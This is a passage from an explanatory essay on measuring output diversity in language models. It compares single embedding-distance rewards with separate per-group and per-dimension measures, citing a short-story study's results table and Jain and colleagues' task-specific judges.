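The most direct remedy is a separate measure for each group or person. In the example, the access group's measure would give B a large advantage, and a system could keep any answer that adds variety for at least one group. None of these text studies fits separate measures, which would require more answers from raters. Treating two texts as different whenever any rater does would require fewer answers, but it would count too many equivalent texts as different. If eleven raters each independently make this mistake on 5% of equivalent pairs,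 at least one rater will make it on 43% of them.

Using several axes can also preserve distinctions that a single distance loses. With one axis for scenery and one for access, A, B and C fall into three different cells, and nobody has to decide which group is right. The short-story paper tested a version of this by rewarding variety in genre, tone, style and named entities. It compared the result with a second model, trained from the same starting point to maximize embedding distance. Higher scores mean more variety.

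| Model | Embedding distance | Genre | Tone | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.174 | 0.413 | 0.532 | 0.546 |
| Trained on embedding distance | 0.230 | 0.546 | 0.360 | 0.237 |
| Trained on separate dimensions | 0.226 | 0.606 | 0.667 | 0.644 |

Training on a single distance made the stories less varied in tone and style, while training on separate dimensions increased that distance almost as much. The second model was rewarded for its genre, tone and style scores, so it was expected to do better on them, but the first model's losses are evidence that a single distance can hide a loss of variety. The human ratings did not include the model trained on distance. The researchers chose the dimensions themselves, and a distinction like wheelchair access would be preserved only if someone had thought of it or if similarity judgments had revealed it.

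Jain and colleagues' task definitions are the best-tested alternative, at least for comparing answers. In preliminary experiments, they replaced DARLING's diversity signal with their judges. They report that this increased variety where the task calls for it and could suppress variety where it doesn't. But a definition for each task can't settle a disagreement between people with the same task. Both groups in the example want a weekend trip, and the phrase "another view or perspective" leaves unclear whether access counts. A system could also condition the measure on the user's stated needs, but Jain and colleagues did not test that.
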